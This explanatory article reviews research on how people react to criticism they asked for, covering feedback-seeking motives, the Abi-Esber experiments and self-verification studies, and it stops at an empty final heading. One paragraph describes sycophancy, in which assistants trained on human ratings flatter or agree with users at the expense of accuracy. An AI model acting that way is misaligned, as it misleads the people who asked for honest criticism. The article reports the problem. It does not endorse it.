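# How People React to Criticism They Asked For

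## What counts as requested criticism, and how reactions to it are measured

Requested criticism is an evaluation, given at a person's request, that points out faults in their work or conduct. A student who asks a tutor what is wrong with a draft essay is requesting criticism, and so is a programmer who pastes code into a chatbot and asks for its flaws. The person being evaluated is the recipient, and the person or system evaluating them is the critic. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists, teachers and management researchers have studied how recipients react, mostly under the broader heading of feedback. Developers of AI assistants became interested more recently, because they train their systems partly on people's ratings.

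Suppose a woman sends the first chapter of her first novel to a critic, who could be a friend, a paid editor or an AI assistant, and asks for a "brutally honest" critique. The critic replies that the first six pages describe a town before any character wants anything, that the two sisters speak in the same voice, and that a literary agent would probably stop reading before page seven. The critique is accurate, in the sense that several experienced editors reading the chapter separately would mark the same faults. She then rates the critique on a form and gives it two stars out of five.

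Her two-star rating doesn't establish that she never wanted honesty, because an accurate list of faults can still be a bad critique. It can be thin, badly ordered or contemptuous, or give no advice on what to do next. The rating alone doesn't show which of these she was marking down, or whether she was marking down the critique at all.

### Requested criticism and its neighbours

*Honest feedback* (2022), a review article on why people fail to absorb feedback, describes feedback as information about recipients' behaviour, performance or understanding that is meant to make them more self-aware and to reinforce or change what they do.

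The definition of feedback covers praise as well as criticism. Macquarie University's *Your annual review isn't helping* (2026) reports that Emma Heine and her team reviewed 173 studies of performance feedback and found 75 different labels for it. More than half of the studies did not specify whether the feedback was positive or negative. *A 25-Year Review of Research on Feedback in Organizations* (2024) likewise concludes that researchers often define feedback only generically. A result about "feedback" may therefore be about praise, and it needs checking before it is applied to criticism.

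Constructive feedback is narrower than criticism. Abi-Esber, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *Just Letting You Know*, use the term for telling people about something specific that they could change to their own benefit. Their experiments use fixable faults that the recipient does not know about and would gain from correcting. Telling a writer that her chapter opens slowly fits this definition. Telling her that publishers have seen too many novels about estranged sisters fits less well, because she can hardly act on it without writing another book, but it is still criticism she asked for.

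Criticism counts as requested if the recipient asked for it, which excludes a colleague's unprompted remark that the opening of her draft drags. In HR Magazine's *Embracing unsolicited advice could help your workforce*, a researcher defines unsolicited workplace advice as guidance or recommendations about work that the recipient did not request, and adds that recipients may suspect the adviser of showing off or trying to take control. People do not often volunteer criticism. In a pilot study by Abi-Esber and colleagues, only 2.6% of the people who dealt with a survey administrator mentioned the food or lipstick on the administrator's face. Someone who wants to know about a fault therefore usually has to seek feedback, which researchers define as deliberately finding out how one is doing, either by asking or by watching how others react. A wish to improve is only one of the motives for doing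 so.

Criticism evaluates what is already there, as in "the first six pages delay the story", while advice suggests what to do next, as in "open with the quarrel on page seven". Most critiques mix the two, but the wording of a request can shift the balance. *Eliciting Advice Instead of Feedback Improves Developmental Input* describes a field experiment with 27,432 workplace comments and two laboratory studies with 806 participants. People asked for forward-looking "advice" wrote more concrete and actionable comments than people asked for "feedback", and in a follow-up study independent raters judged concrete comments of this kind more useful. A request for a brutally honest critique doesn't ask for advice, so it may well produce a judgment without suggestions. A writer who rates that critique two stars has a reasonable complaint.

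Praise, which approves of the work, is the easiest neighbour to tell apart in theory, though real critics usually mix it in.

Some criticism falls between requested and unrequested. An employee does not ask for a compulsory annual review, although she may ask her manager questions during it. Her employer may also tie the review to a bonus or promotion, and Heine's team found that managers tend to overrate performance in formal evaluations because the formal setting raises the risk of conflict. The criticism she receives has therefore probably been softened. A researcher who submits a paper to a journal asks for publication, and the referees' objections come with the decision. One useful test is whether the recipient would have received the criticism without asking for anything. The employee would still have been reviewed, whereas the researcher would have received no objections if she had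 not submitted her paper, though most researchers would prefer to be accepted without them.

Much of the experimental evidence comes from this middle ground, where people volunteer for a study but don't request the particular criticism they get. This is because the researcher decides who gets criticised in a randomised experiment. Separate evidence is needed to show that these volunteers react the way people who asked outright would.

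### Four outcomes

Researchers who study reactions to criticism measure at least four things, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

The most immediate reaction is emotional. The recipient might feel embarrassed, angry, or relieved that somebody has finally said it. *Structural validity and invariance of the Feedback Perceptions Questionnaire* (Strijbos, Pat El and Narciss) measures this emotional response, or affect, separately from perceived fairness, usefulness, acceptance and willingness to improve. The paper tested the questionnaire on 1,486 secondary school students who read a fictional scenario. This is a sensible way to check the structure of the scales, but imagined criticism may hurt less than criticism of one's own work.

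Perceived accuracy is the extent to which the recipient believes the faults described in the critique are there. It can differ from the critique's actual accuracy, which an outside judge has to establish.

Researchers differ in what they ask people to rate. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, asked people who had discussed policy questions with an AI assistant how respectful and trustworthy it was and how satisfied they were with the conversation. Other researchers have asked people to rate the critique itself. A writer can find a critic rude and the critique excellent, and if she can give only one star rating, she has to decide how to weigh the two.

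The final measure is uptake, which means that the recipient acts on the criticism, for instance by revising. Whether the work then improves is a separate question. In a separate study, Naveed and Fain had people draft emails and revise them after feedback from an AI assistant. People whose assistant was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement added an average of 14.65 words, compared with 6.69 for people whose assistant was instructed to be gently supportive. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, though Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the task may have been too easy to show one.

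The best-known account of how such outcomes connect is a staged model that Ilgen and colleagues published in 1979. In Zyberaj (2026), in *Examining the relationship between supervisory feedback characteristics and employee feedback processing*, the stages are perceiving the feedback, accepting it, wanting to respond and intending to respond, and a recipient can drop out at any of them. Among the 24 studies that Zyberaj collected is one by Kinicki and colleagues (2004) of 128 bank employees, who reported how favourable their feedback was, how credible they found its source, and how they responded at each stage. The correlations were these:

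| Stage | Favourable feedback | Credible source |
|---|---|---|
| Judged it accurate | .50 | .36 |
| Accepted it | .26 | .50 |
| Wanted to respond | .16 (not significant) | .31 |
| Intended to respond | .16 (not significant) | .39 |

Employees tended to see favourable feedback as accurate, but how favourable it was had little relation to whether they intended to act on it. The credibility of the source mattered at every stage. These findings come from self-reports in one modest sample, and Zyberaj also lists a study with a different result. In that experiment, by Kacmar and colleagues (2009) with 86 students, favourable feedback correlated at .62 with intentions. Neither study shows what people went on to do, since people don't always act on their intentions.

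Boehler, Rogers and colleagues (2006), in *An investigation of medical student reactions to feedback*, measured both performance and satisfaction. They taught 33 medical students to tie a two-handed surgical knot, filmed them, and randomly assigned them to hear either specific criticism of their technique or scripted compliments such as "great job". Three surgical faculty members, who did not know which group each student was in, scored the films from 0 to 32. Scores rose from 15.87 to 21.98 among students who heard criticism, and from 15.39 to 17.00 among those who heard compliments, an increase that was not statistically significant. The complimented students rated their satisfaction with the instruction at an average of 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the criticised students at 5.0.

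The students who received criticism learned more but were less satisfied than those who received compliments. Their rating was only one point lower, though, and 5.0 out of 7 is still fairly good. Boehler and colleagues note that they limited the criticism to one or two suggestions, to match the time spent on compliments, and that this brevity may have lowered satisfaction. None of the students had specifically asked for criticism.

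Measures can also disagree in the novelist's case. She reads the critique in the evening, feels wretched and gives it two stars. By morning she concedes that the opening is slow, and three weeks later she has improved the chapter by cutting the six pages to one. The critique looks like a failure if judged only by her rating and a success if judged only by the two drafts. She could also give five stars, thank the critic warmly and change nothing. Or she might feel calm because she has decided that the critic doesn't understand literary fiction. If she decided that to spare herself, her response is defensive, meaning that it protects her self-image instead of using the information. If the critic really doesn't understand literary fiction, her judgement is correct, though the two cases can look identical from the outside.

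### Why the rating needs explaining

Stated preferences are what people say they want, and revealed preferences are what their choices and ratings favour. On criticism, the two do not obviously agree. The stated preference is fairly clear. Abi-Esber and colleagues cite a survey of 899 full-time employees in which 72% identified critical feedback from managers as something that would help their careers but that they were not getting. The novelist's request is also a stated preference, and her two-star rating at least hints at a different one.

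Psychologists offer two motives that could produce the hint, and the two can conflict. Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself, and be seen, favourably. Self-verification is the motive to have others confirm what one already believes about oneself, good or bad. If the writer thinks her chapter is brilliant, the critique frustrates both motives. If she privately suspects that it is weak, the critique frustrates only the first and satisfies the second, so she might rate it more favourably.

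Developers also use ratings to train AI assistants. They train a reward model on human ratings or choices to predict which responses people will prefer, then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The worry is that this encourages sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. Naveed and Fain note earlier evidence that human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when those responses are no more truthful. If the novelist marks down a human editor, the editor may soften the next letter. If many users mark down critical answers and a developer trains on those ratings, the assistant can become less critical even with people who would have been glad of the criticism.

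A low rating of requested criticism may be a reaction to being criticised, a fair verdict on a poor critique, or both. In the novelist's case, it would help to know how she would have rated an equally careful critique that admired the chapter, and how a reader with no stake in the chapter would rate the critique she got. If that reader also gives it two stars, her rating looks fair. If the reader gives it four, something about being the recipient lowered her rating by two stars. She may have been hurt, or she may know something the outsider doesn't, such as what she most needed help with.

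Researchers call it outcome bias when people rate a critique by how favourable its verdict was rather than by its quality. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg and colleagues (2023) invited authors, reviewers and meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviewers, to evaluate reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors scored reviews that recommended rejection 1.4 points lower on average than reviews that recommended acceptance. This gap alone doesn't establish outcome bias, because the reviews that recommended rejection may also have been worse. Ratings from people other than the authors help separate the two explanations. Ratings can also be biased for reasons unrelated to the verdict. In a randomised trial at the same conference, evaluators gave higher marks to reviews that were longer but contained no additional information.

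*The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) proposes separating the two explanations by timing. Authors would first see only the parts of a review that describe the paper's strengths and show how well the reviewer understood it, and would rate the review on those. They would see the scores and criticisms afterwards. This should keep the verdict from influencing the rating, but it also means that authors rate a review before reading any of its criticism.

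## Why people ask for criticism, and what asking changes

When someone asks for criticism and gives an accurate answer two stars, whether that is surprising depends partly on what they hoped to get. The usual account of why people ask comes from *Feedback as an Individual Resource* (1983), by the management researchers Susan Ashford and Larry Cummings. Researchers had mostly treated feedback as something managers give to employees. Ashford and Cummings argued that employees also seek it out when they expect the value of knowing how they are doing to outweigh the drawbacks of getting that information.

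Asking for criticism is useful mainly because it reduces uncertainty. An employee who learns that her reports are too long can shorten them, and she also learns that her manager cares more about brevity than completeness. But finding the right person and questioning them takes effort. An employee who asks "What did I do wrong in that meeting?" can also lose face, because she admits that she is unsure of herself and may alert her manager to a mistake he had missed. She may also misread the answer.

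These drawbacks differ between the two ways of seeking feedback. Asking outright is much more embarrassing than watching how others react, but it usually gets a clearer answer, since a watcher has to guess what the reactions mean. For example, a writer can avoid an awkward conversation by lending her brother a chapter and noting how long he takes to finish it. But if he takes three weeks, she can't tell whether the chapter is dull or he has been busy.

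The account also implies that when asking becomes easier, people will ask even when they want criticism less. A writer will probably ask a former tutor to criticize a chapter only if she badly needs the tutor's opinion. Pasting the same chapter into a chatbot takes a minute, and nobody she knows will find out. Some people who ask a chatbot for harsh criticism may therefore be only mildly interested in getting it.

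*How Are We Doing After 30 Years?* (Anseel and colleagues, 2015) tested much of this account in a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of earlier studies. Employees sought more feedback when they were younger, were newer to their jobs, had high self-esteem, often received positive feedback, or were on good terms with the person they would be asking. Uncertain people sought less feedback, although the theory predicts that they would seek more because they have more to learn from it. Uncertainty may increase the risk of losing face by asking as well as the value of the answer. The link between seeking feedback and job performance was small.

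These are correlations, mostly from workplaces, but they suggest that people who ask for criticism are not a random sample of those who could use it. Many are confident and used to praise. Some may ask because they expect more praise, and a list of faults will surprise them more than it would someone who had been too worried to ask.

### What "be honest" can mean

People can want feedback for reasons other than improvement. In *Impression Management in the Feedback-Seeking Process* (1991), Elizabeth Morrison and Robert Bies distinguished three motives: getting useful information, protecting or raising one's self-esteem, and controlling how one looks to others. They focused mainly on the third. They proposed, for example, that employees time their requests to follow a success or to catch the manager in a good mood, and that asking can itself make a good impression.

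The novelist who asked for a brutally honest critique could have had any of these motives. If she plans to send her chapter to literary agents next month and still has time to rewrite it, "be honest" means "leave nothing out", and a critic who tells her that the two sisters in the chapter speak in the same voice has done what she asked.

Suppose someone has just finished two years of work and hopes it is good. Her friends will say they loved it whatever they think, so their praise tells her little. If she asks a friend to be brutally honest and the friend still loves it, she can believe the praise. She is asking for honesty because she wants praise she can believe, though she may not realise it, and a list of faults doesn't give her that.

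She might also ask for criticism aloud in her writing group. Telling eight people to tear the chapter apart shows that she is serious about writing and can take criticism. It would suit this purpose if the group named two moderate faults that she could accept graciously. A long list read aloud to the group would embarrass her, and sending it privately would do nothing for her reputation.

An observer could sometimes tell these motives apart by seeing whether people still ask when the circumstances change. A writer who only wants to improve a book has little reason to ask for criticism once it has gone to the printer, and one who only wants to look open-minded has little reason to ask if nobody else will know. Most real requests probably come from a mix of motives, and the person asking may not know how much each one matters.

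Ashford and Anne Tsui found evidence in *Self-Regulation for Managerial Effectiveness* (1991) that asking for criticism can improve a person's reputation as well as inform them. Managers who tended to seek negative feedback had a more accurate idea of how their superiors, peers and subordinates judged their work, and these colleagues thought them more effective. Colleagues thought less of managers who tended to seek positive feedback.

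The study doesn't show that seeking negative feedback made the managers more effective, since effective managers may be more willing to hear about their faults. But if colleagues respect people who ask for criticism, even a manager who cares only about appearances has a good reason to ask for it.

People also want different feedback as they gain experience. Stacey Finkelstein and Ayelet Fishbach, in *Tell Me What I Did Wrong* (2012), compared novices with experts in language learning, environmental causes and the use of consumer products. Novices tended to seek and respond to positive feedback, and experts to negative feedback. Finkelstein and Fishbach argued that novices are still deciding whether to commit themselves, and positive feedback strengthens their commitment. Experts, they argued, have already committed, and negative feedback shows them that they aren't progressing fast enough.

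The novelist is writing her first book, so on this account she is more likely than an established author to want encouragement. Her request for criticism can still be sincere, because a beginner can want to know her faults and also need a reason to go on. A critique that lists only her faults doesn't give her that reason.

### How much people want criticism, and how much others think they do

Abi-Esber and colleagues carried out the most direct tests of how much people want to hear about their faults. In each of their five experiments, which had 1,984 participants in total, some people were givers, who had noticed a fault in somebody else, and others were recipients, who had the fault. Givers estimated how much the recipient wanted to hear about it, and recipients reported how much they wanted to. The averages in the table are on a scale from 0 to 10, except in Experiment 5, where the scale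 started at 1.

| Experiment | Participants and setting | Givers' estimate | Recipients' own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 721 adults imagining faults at work | 6.16 | 7.66 |
| 2 | 398 adults recalling a real fault | 5.43 | 7.28 |
| 3 | 50 pairs of friends, roommates or partners, live | 5.18 | 6.98 |
| 4 | 561 adults recalling a fault that nobody had mentioned | 4.21 | 7.80 |
| 5 | 102 pairs of students in a speaking contest | 5.24 | 7.25 |

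The givers' figure for Experiment 4 is from the control group, because two other groups of givers received help with their estimates.

Givers consistently underestimated how much recipients wanted feedback. In Experiment 1, each participant considered three of ten workplace faults, ranging from sweat stains on a shirt to rude emails. The gap was statistically significant for eight of the ten, all but food in the teeth and ripped trousers. It was also wider for the more serious faults, where givers estimated recipients' desire for feedback at 5.34 and recipients rated it 7.55. For the less serious faults, the figures were 6.97 and 7.78. Imagining a close friend instead of a stranger didn't reliably narrow the gap.

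In Experiment 2, givers who had kept quiet about the fault they remembered estimated the other person's desire to know at 4.40, while those who had spoken up estimated it at 5.96. The lower estimate may have kept people quiet, or they may have made it afterwards to justify their silence. Recipients' desire to know was similar whether anybody had told them (7.50) or not (6.96).

The participants in Experiment 3 were pairs of people who knew each other well. Over Zoom, one member of each pair chose a topic for constructive feedback, such as spending too much time on the phone or taking too long to get ready. The other saw a two- or three-word description of the topic, then said how much they wanted to hear more. Given a hypothetical choice, 86% of recipients said they would prefer to get the feedback, but only 48% of givers said they would prefer to give it. The pairs then had the conversation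 regardless of their answers.

In Experiment 5 of *Underestimating the Desire for Feedback*, one student in each pair gave a practice speech, heard the other's comments, and gave the speech again for a chance to win a $50 gift card. The partner would receive $25 if the speaker won. The speakers' desire for feedback rose from 7.25 to 7.68 as the time to receive it approached. According to the paper's supplement, the partners' desire to give feedback fell from 7.09 to 5.88 over the same period.

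People might say they want feedback because they think they should, and then resent getting it. Abi-Esber and colleagues considered this possibility, which would mean that givers are right about recipients and recipients are wrong about themselves. Experiment 5 provides some evidence against it. Speakers expected the feedback to be worth 7.24 out of 10 to them and afterwards rated it at 7.55, a small but statistically significant rise. They also felt much less discomfort than they had predicted, by 1.22 standard deviations. According to the supplement, they rated their enjoyment of receiving the feedback at 8.23 out of 10, whereas their partners had guessed 6.67.

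In the paper's report of Experiment 3, the description and the averages conflict. Abi-Esber and colleagues write that recipients found the feedback slightly, but not significantly, more valuable than they had expected, yet the printed averages fall from 7.09 before the conversation to 6.61 after it. Either the averages or the description must contain an error. In Behavioral Scientist's *Give More Feedback*, an article for general readers, Abi-Esber and Schroeder repeat that recipients valued the feedback more afterwards and conclude that people really do value feedback. Since the change wasn't statistically significant, the experiment is weak evidence for a rise or a fall. Recipients still valued the feedback more than givers thought they had (5.45).

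In all five experiments, givers underestimated how valuable recipients would find the feedback. They overestimated recipients' discomfort in Experiments 1, 4 and 5, underestimated it in Experiment 2, and were about right in Experiment 3. People who hold back criticism may therefore sometimes be right that it will be uncomfortable but wrong about whether the recipient would want it. When people in the pilot study explained why they hadn't told a researcher about a smudge on her face, only 3% of their reasons mentioned that speaking up might have helped her.

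Experiment 4 tested two ways of improving givers' estimates of how much the recipient wanted to know about a fault. Givers who first imagined having the fault themselves gave an average estimate of 5.75. Those who imagined a third person delivering the feedback, which was meant to remove the effect of their own embarrassment, averaged 5.06. Both averages were more accurate than the control group's 4.21, but well below the recipients' 7.80.

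The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for its causes. Although Abi-Esber and colleagues registered their main prediction before each experiment, the supplement shows that they later changed part of the analysis of causes. They had planned to test whether givers' discomfort and fear of harming the relationship accounted for the gap, but instead used these to predict the givers' estimates.

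In *You Can Handle the Truth* (2018), Emma Levine and Taya Cohen found that people make a similar error about honesty in general. As Abi-Esber and colleagues summarise the experiments, people avoid honest conversations because they expect others to react worse than they do. Close partners found these conversations more enjoyable, more meaningful and better for feeling connected than the people who started them had predicted. But an honest conversation need not contain criticism, as when someone confesses a fear to her husband.

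If this error is common, critics may soften requested criticism more than the recipient would like. The novelist's friend might mention the slow opening but not the identical voices, believing she doesn't want to hear more than one fault. She would then have an incomplete list, and might think the friend hadn't read the chapter closely.

Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, was a behavioural scientist at Harvard Business School. Journals have retracted other papers she co-wrote because of problems with the data, so it is reasonable to ask who handled the data in this one. Many Co-Authors, a website set up to collect this information, invited all 143 of her co-authors to answer. On its page about this paper, *Living #5* (2023), Abi-Esber, Abel and Schroeder each answered that Gino had not been involved in collecting data for the pilot study or any of the five experiments. In a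 joint statement, they added that she had not analysed the data either, that they had found the raw data and materials for every study, and that an internal audit had uncovered nothing that would affect the interpretation of the results.

This is reassuring but not independent, because the auditors were auditing their own paper and the organisers of Many Co-Authors post the answers they receive without vetting them. But the data are public, so outsiders can check the results. The PubMed entry for Abi-Esber and colleagues had no retraction notice in March 2026.

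A more important limitation for this subject is that none of the recipients had asked for the feedback. The researchers assigned them to receive it, or to imagine or remember needing it. The 86% in Experiment 3 who said they would choose to get it came closest to asking. The speakers in Experiment 5 also heard an average of 5.50 positive comments and only 3.88 negative ones. Their enjoyment may have come mostly from the praise, and the experiment had no group that heard only criticism.

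### Does having asked soften the reaction?

People could take criticism better when they asked for it and still react badly to it. Suppose that writers give a critique one star when they didn't ask for it, the same critique three stars when they did, and an equally careful but admiring critique five stars. Asking would have raised the critique's rating by two stars, but the writers who asked would still rate criticism below praise.

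Most of the research on the first claim concerns advice, which does not always point out a fault. Blaine Landis, Colin Fisher and Jochen Menges ran three studies for *How Employees React to Unsolicited and Solicited Advice in the Workplace* (2022). They mapped who gave advice to whom in an organisation, had employees record the solicited and unsolicited advice they received over two working weeks, and ran an experiment that varied whether the recipient had asked for advice. Employees tended to think that people who gave unsolicited advice were serving themselves and that people who gave solicited advice wanted to help. These beliefs affected how much employees used the advice, learned from it and improved their performance.

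Cambridge Judge Business School's *Tainted suggestions* quotes the researchers as saying that unrequested advice loses value "even when it comes from close relations," such as friends.

If the novelist asked her friend to point out faults, she can hardly accuse him of doing it to show off. Asking removes this common reason for resenting criticism, but does less about others, such as discovering that the chapter is worse than she thought. The first two studies also have a weakness. People choose whom to ask, and usually choose somebody who knows the subject, so solicited advice may be better than unsolicited advice. The experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided who had asked.

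People can also agree to hear advice they didn't ask for. The two experiments in *Advise with Permission?* compared advice that people agreed to hear when it was offered, advice volunteered without an offer, and advice imposed after the recipient had declined it. In the first experiment, recipients rated imposed advice lowest for quality and were least willing to follow it. They were more willing to follow advice they had agreed to hear than volunteered advice only when the task was highly personal. The second experiment, with people who weren't students, found bigger differences between agreed-to and volunteered advice. Writing a first novel is highly personal, so the novelist's permission could matter a good deal, although accepting an offer is a weaker step than making a request.

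Asking for advice is also different from wanting it. *The contextual effects of advice solicitation on advice outcomes* describes a survey about recent conversations and a study of imagined ones, both of which distinguished between asking for advice and being open to it. People who wanted some advice responded better to what they received. People found unsolicited advice less useful than solicited advice and were less likely to follow it, but the effect of asking depended on whether they had wanted advice. A writer might ask her writing group for advice without wanting an answer, and asking in that way probably protects her less against disappointment.

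*The impact of critical feedback choice on students' revision, performance, learning* (Cutumisu and Schwartz, 2018) describes students aged 13 and 14 who designed posters on a computer and could choose between critical and confirming feedback. They remembered the critical feedback better. Choosing to hear what is wrong with a poster is close to requesting criticism, though the students picked from set options and didn't have to approach anyone.

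An experiment with Posterlet, a game of this kind, tested whether letting players choose their feedback mattered. Critical feedback was associated with more revision and better performance among both players who chose their feedback and those who didn't. The two groups did not differ in learning, in revision, or in the time they spent on their posters. This is evidence against the idea that people have to ask for criticism to benefit from it. Choosing could still have a small effect that the experiment missed, or affect how players felt about the criticism or would have rated it, which these outcomes don't cover.

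A clear recent account of unrequested criticism comes from peer reviewers. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, used an AI system to check reviews of papers submitted for its 2025 meeting. The system checked for vague comments, possible misunderstandings of the paper and an unprofessional tone, then emailed suggestions to the reviewers after they had submitted their reviews. The reviewers had not asked for these suggestions and were free to ignore them. In *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 of these reviewers and interviewed nine.

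Some reviewers were annoyed. "I don't like this AI. It's like a critic," said one, who had considered his review finished. He added that senior reviewers might wonder why they needed a machine to tell them how to do their job. Another reviewer was pleased that the system had reminded him to be polite and helped him give authors more practical suggestions.

The survey answers were lukewarm. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral, the reviewers averaged 4.51 on whether the comments were relevant and 4.49 on whether they would use such a tool again. Their average of 3.88 on whether the comments were constructive was not reliably different from neutral. Of the reviewers, 78.4% said they had intended to revise their reviews, but 56.9% did. In a trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, the organisers found that reviewers revised only about a quarter, so the survey probably attracted reviewers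 who were unusually interested in the subject.

More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, with a correlation of −0.30, but Finkelstein and Fishbach's experts sought out negative feedback and responded to it. These results could both be true if experts welcome criticism from a source they respect on questions they care about. Several reviewers complained that the AI system gave generic advice about wording when they wanted help judging the paper. However, the sample is small, and a single correlation of this size could easily have another explanation.

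Chen and colleagues' study does not show that the reviewers were irritated because they hadn't asked for the comments. The comments also came late, came from a machine, and were often shallow, and the study had no comparison group of reviewers who had requested them. A reviewer who had asked for a critique of her review and was told to add more references might have been just as irritated, or more so.

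Very little evidence compares the same criticism with and without a request. The Posterlet research comes closest, but it compared chosen with assigned feedback and measured learning and behaviour. The experiment by Landis, Fisher and Menges varied whether people had asked, but they received advice rather than criticism. None of these researchers gave the same list of faults to people who had asked for it and people who had not, and then had both groups rate it.

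Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with writers. The researchers could invite writers to submit short stories and let a random half choose between a critical and an admiring review. Each writer in the other half would get the kind of review that a paired writer in the first half had chosen. The reviewers would not know which writers had chosen. Because the pairing gives both groups the same mix of reviews, a difference in how they rated the critical ones would be evidence about the effect of choosing. To find out whether writers who chose criticism still rate it lower than admiration, the researchers would also have to send some of them the admiring review instead, overriding their request and explaining afterwards.

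The claim that people who ask for criticism still react badly hasn't yet been tested directly. It has less support than its popularity suggests, and some evidence counts against it. Asking seems to make people think better of an adviser's motives. Most recipients in Experiments 3 and 5 said they would choose to hear feedback, and the speakers found the feedback less uncomfortable and slightly more valuable than they had expected. Even the medical students in the knot-tying study were fairly satisfied after criticism they hadn't specifically asked for.

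But much of this favourable evidence is about small, fixable faults. A student who hears that he speaks too fast can slow down in his second speech a few minutes later. The novelist who hears that both sisters sound the same may have to rewrite every scene they share. Nobody has tested whether people who ask for that kind of criticism are as pleased to get it.

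## Why criticism can feel bad and still seem true

The novelist felt wretched about her critique in the evening, and by morning she had conceded that her opening was slow. She may have changed her mind overnight, or she may have believed the critic from the start and disliked hearing it. Psychologists have studied this difference between how criticism feels and whether it seems true mostly by comparing people who think well of themselves with people who don't, since self-enhancement and self-verification lead to different predictions about people with a poor opinion of themselves.

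### Two theories, four cases

Self-enhancement theory predicts that everyone prefers praise to criticism. A stronger version also predicts that people who think poorly of themselves want praise the most, because they have the greatest need to raise their self-esteem.

Self-verification theory, which the psychologist William Swann developed in the 1980s, starts from the idea that people need to know what to expect. They form views of themselves partly by noticing how others treat them, then rely on those views to predict events and decide what to do. For example, a woman who has long thought of herself as a weak writer knows which commissions to turn down. Lavish praise unsettles her because she worries that she has been wrong about herself for years or that her admirer will be disappointed later. Criticism that fits her own opinion raises neither worry.

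| The recipient's own view | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Welcome on both theories | Unwelcome on both theories |
| Unfavourable | Welcome on self-enhancement, unwelcome on self-verification | Unwelcome on self-enhancement, welcome on self-verification |

People who think well of themselves may like praise because it is favourable or because it matches their view of themselves. To tell these motives apart, researchers need to study people with an unfavourable view of themselves, who are a minority. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy*, estimate that roughly 70% of people in an unselected sample have positive self-views. If researchers find that people like praise without measuring their self-views, either motive could explain the result.

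The self-view also has to concern the same thing as the feedback. A writer can have high self-esteem and a low opinion of her dialogue. Kwang and Swann left out a study that measured people's views of their social skills and then their predictions about a spatial task, because self-verification theory makes no clear prediction there. The relevant self-view for the novelist is her opinion of this chapter, or of herself as a writer.

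### The crossfire experiment

In 1975 the psychologist J. Sidney Shrauger suggested that both theories were right, but about different reactions. How people felt about feedback would depend on how favourable it was, and how accurate they thought it was would depend on how well it fitted their self-view. Testing this properly meant measuring both reactions in the same people, which Swann, Griffin and colleagues set out to do in *The Cognitive-Affective Crossfire* (1987).

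The participants were 106 psychology students who had scored in the top or bottom fifth of a large group on a questionnaire about social confidence, with statements such as "I have no doubts about my social competence". Five were later dropped because they had become suspicious of the procedure.

Each student read aloud passages from Desmond Morris's *The Naked Ape* while an evaluator supposedly watched through a soundproof one-way mirror. Five minutes later the experimenter brought in a handwritten evaluation that the researchers had prepared in advance. The favourable version described someone who seemed socially self-confident and comfortable around strangers, while the unfavourable version described someone who seemed anxious around strangers and doubtful of their own social competence.

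The students then rated the accuracy of the evaluation and the competence of the evaluator, and answered two questions about how much they liked the evaluator. They also filled in a checklist that measured depression, anxiety and hostility. The table shows the averages. Higher mood scores mean a better mood.

| Measure | Confident, praised | Confident, criticised | Unconfident, praised | Unconfident, criticised |
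|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (5 to 45) | 32.45 | 10.50 | 20.62 | 29.22 |
| Evaluator's competence (4 to 36) | 26.29 | 12.11 | 18.19 | 22.47 |
| Mood (0 to 89) | 67.09 | 55.05 | 59.85 | 51.97 |
| Liking for the evaluator | 12.90 | 7.00 | 12.92 | 10.07 |

Unconfident students thought the criticism was more accurate than the praise, and considered evaluators who criticised them more competent. The criticism still put them in a worse mood. Swann and his co-authors called this a crossfire between thinking and feeling. Confident students had no such conflict, because they disliked the criticism and thought it was wrong.

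When students judged how accurate the feedback was, its match with their self-view accounted for 88% of the variation that the experimental conditions explained, and how favourable it was accounted for 5%. The match made no detectable difference to their mood. Praise also did not affect the mood of unconfident students more strongly than that of confident ones, which counts against the stronger version of self-enhancement theory.

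The order of the questions also affected the mood scores. When the mood checklist came first, praised students scored 14.7 points higher than criticised ones. When it came after the questions about accuracy and competence, the gap was only 5.0 points. Judgements of accuracy were much the same in either order. The bad feeling may have faded in the few minutes spent on the other questions, or answering them may have calmed people down. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

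Swann and colleagues proposed that feelings come from a fast system that registers little more than whether something is a threat. A slower system compares the feedback with what the person remembers about herself and accepts it if the two agree. On this account, the novelist would be hurt by "an agent would stop reading before page seven" before she had thought about whether it was true.

The unconfident students had some reason to believe that they came across as ill at ease, so they were not simply biased towards bad news. Two observers who watched the speeches rated the confident students as more sociable and self-assured, with an average of 95.9 against 85.1 for the unconfident students. The observers also guessed who had high self-esteem more often than they would have by chance. Similarly, a writer who accepts criticism because she already suspected that her chapter was weak may have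 judged it correctly.

### Choosing a critic

If comparing feedback with one's self-view takes time and attention, people who are short of attention should default to preferring praise. Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in 1990 by having people choose an interaction partner. According to Hixon and Swann (1993), participants who could give the choice their full attention picked partners who saw them as they saw themselves, while those who couldn't picked partners who viewed them favourably, even when they viewed themselves less favourably.

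Some of the best evidence for the two-step account is that people's preference for feedback that fits their view of themselves disappears when their attention runs short. But the participants were choosing whom to meet, so they hadn't yet been hurt by anything a partner said.

In 1992, Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler also studied how people choose evaluators. For their first study, which had 81 participants, Kwang and Swann report small correlations of .14 for self-enhancement and .13 for self-verification. These figures may be wrong, because Kwang and Swann give the same two numbers on the line above for a different study of 227 people, and one pair could be a copying error.

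In another experiment, people with a poor opinion of themselves chose a critical partner even when they could have taken part in a different study instead. A wish to avoid disappointing an admirer doesn't explain this choice very well, since the other study would also have let them avoid one. The result suggests that someone who doubts her chapter could deliberately pick the harshest reader in her writing group and still go home miserable.

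### What the pooled studies found

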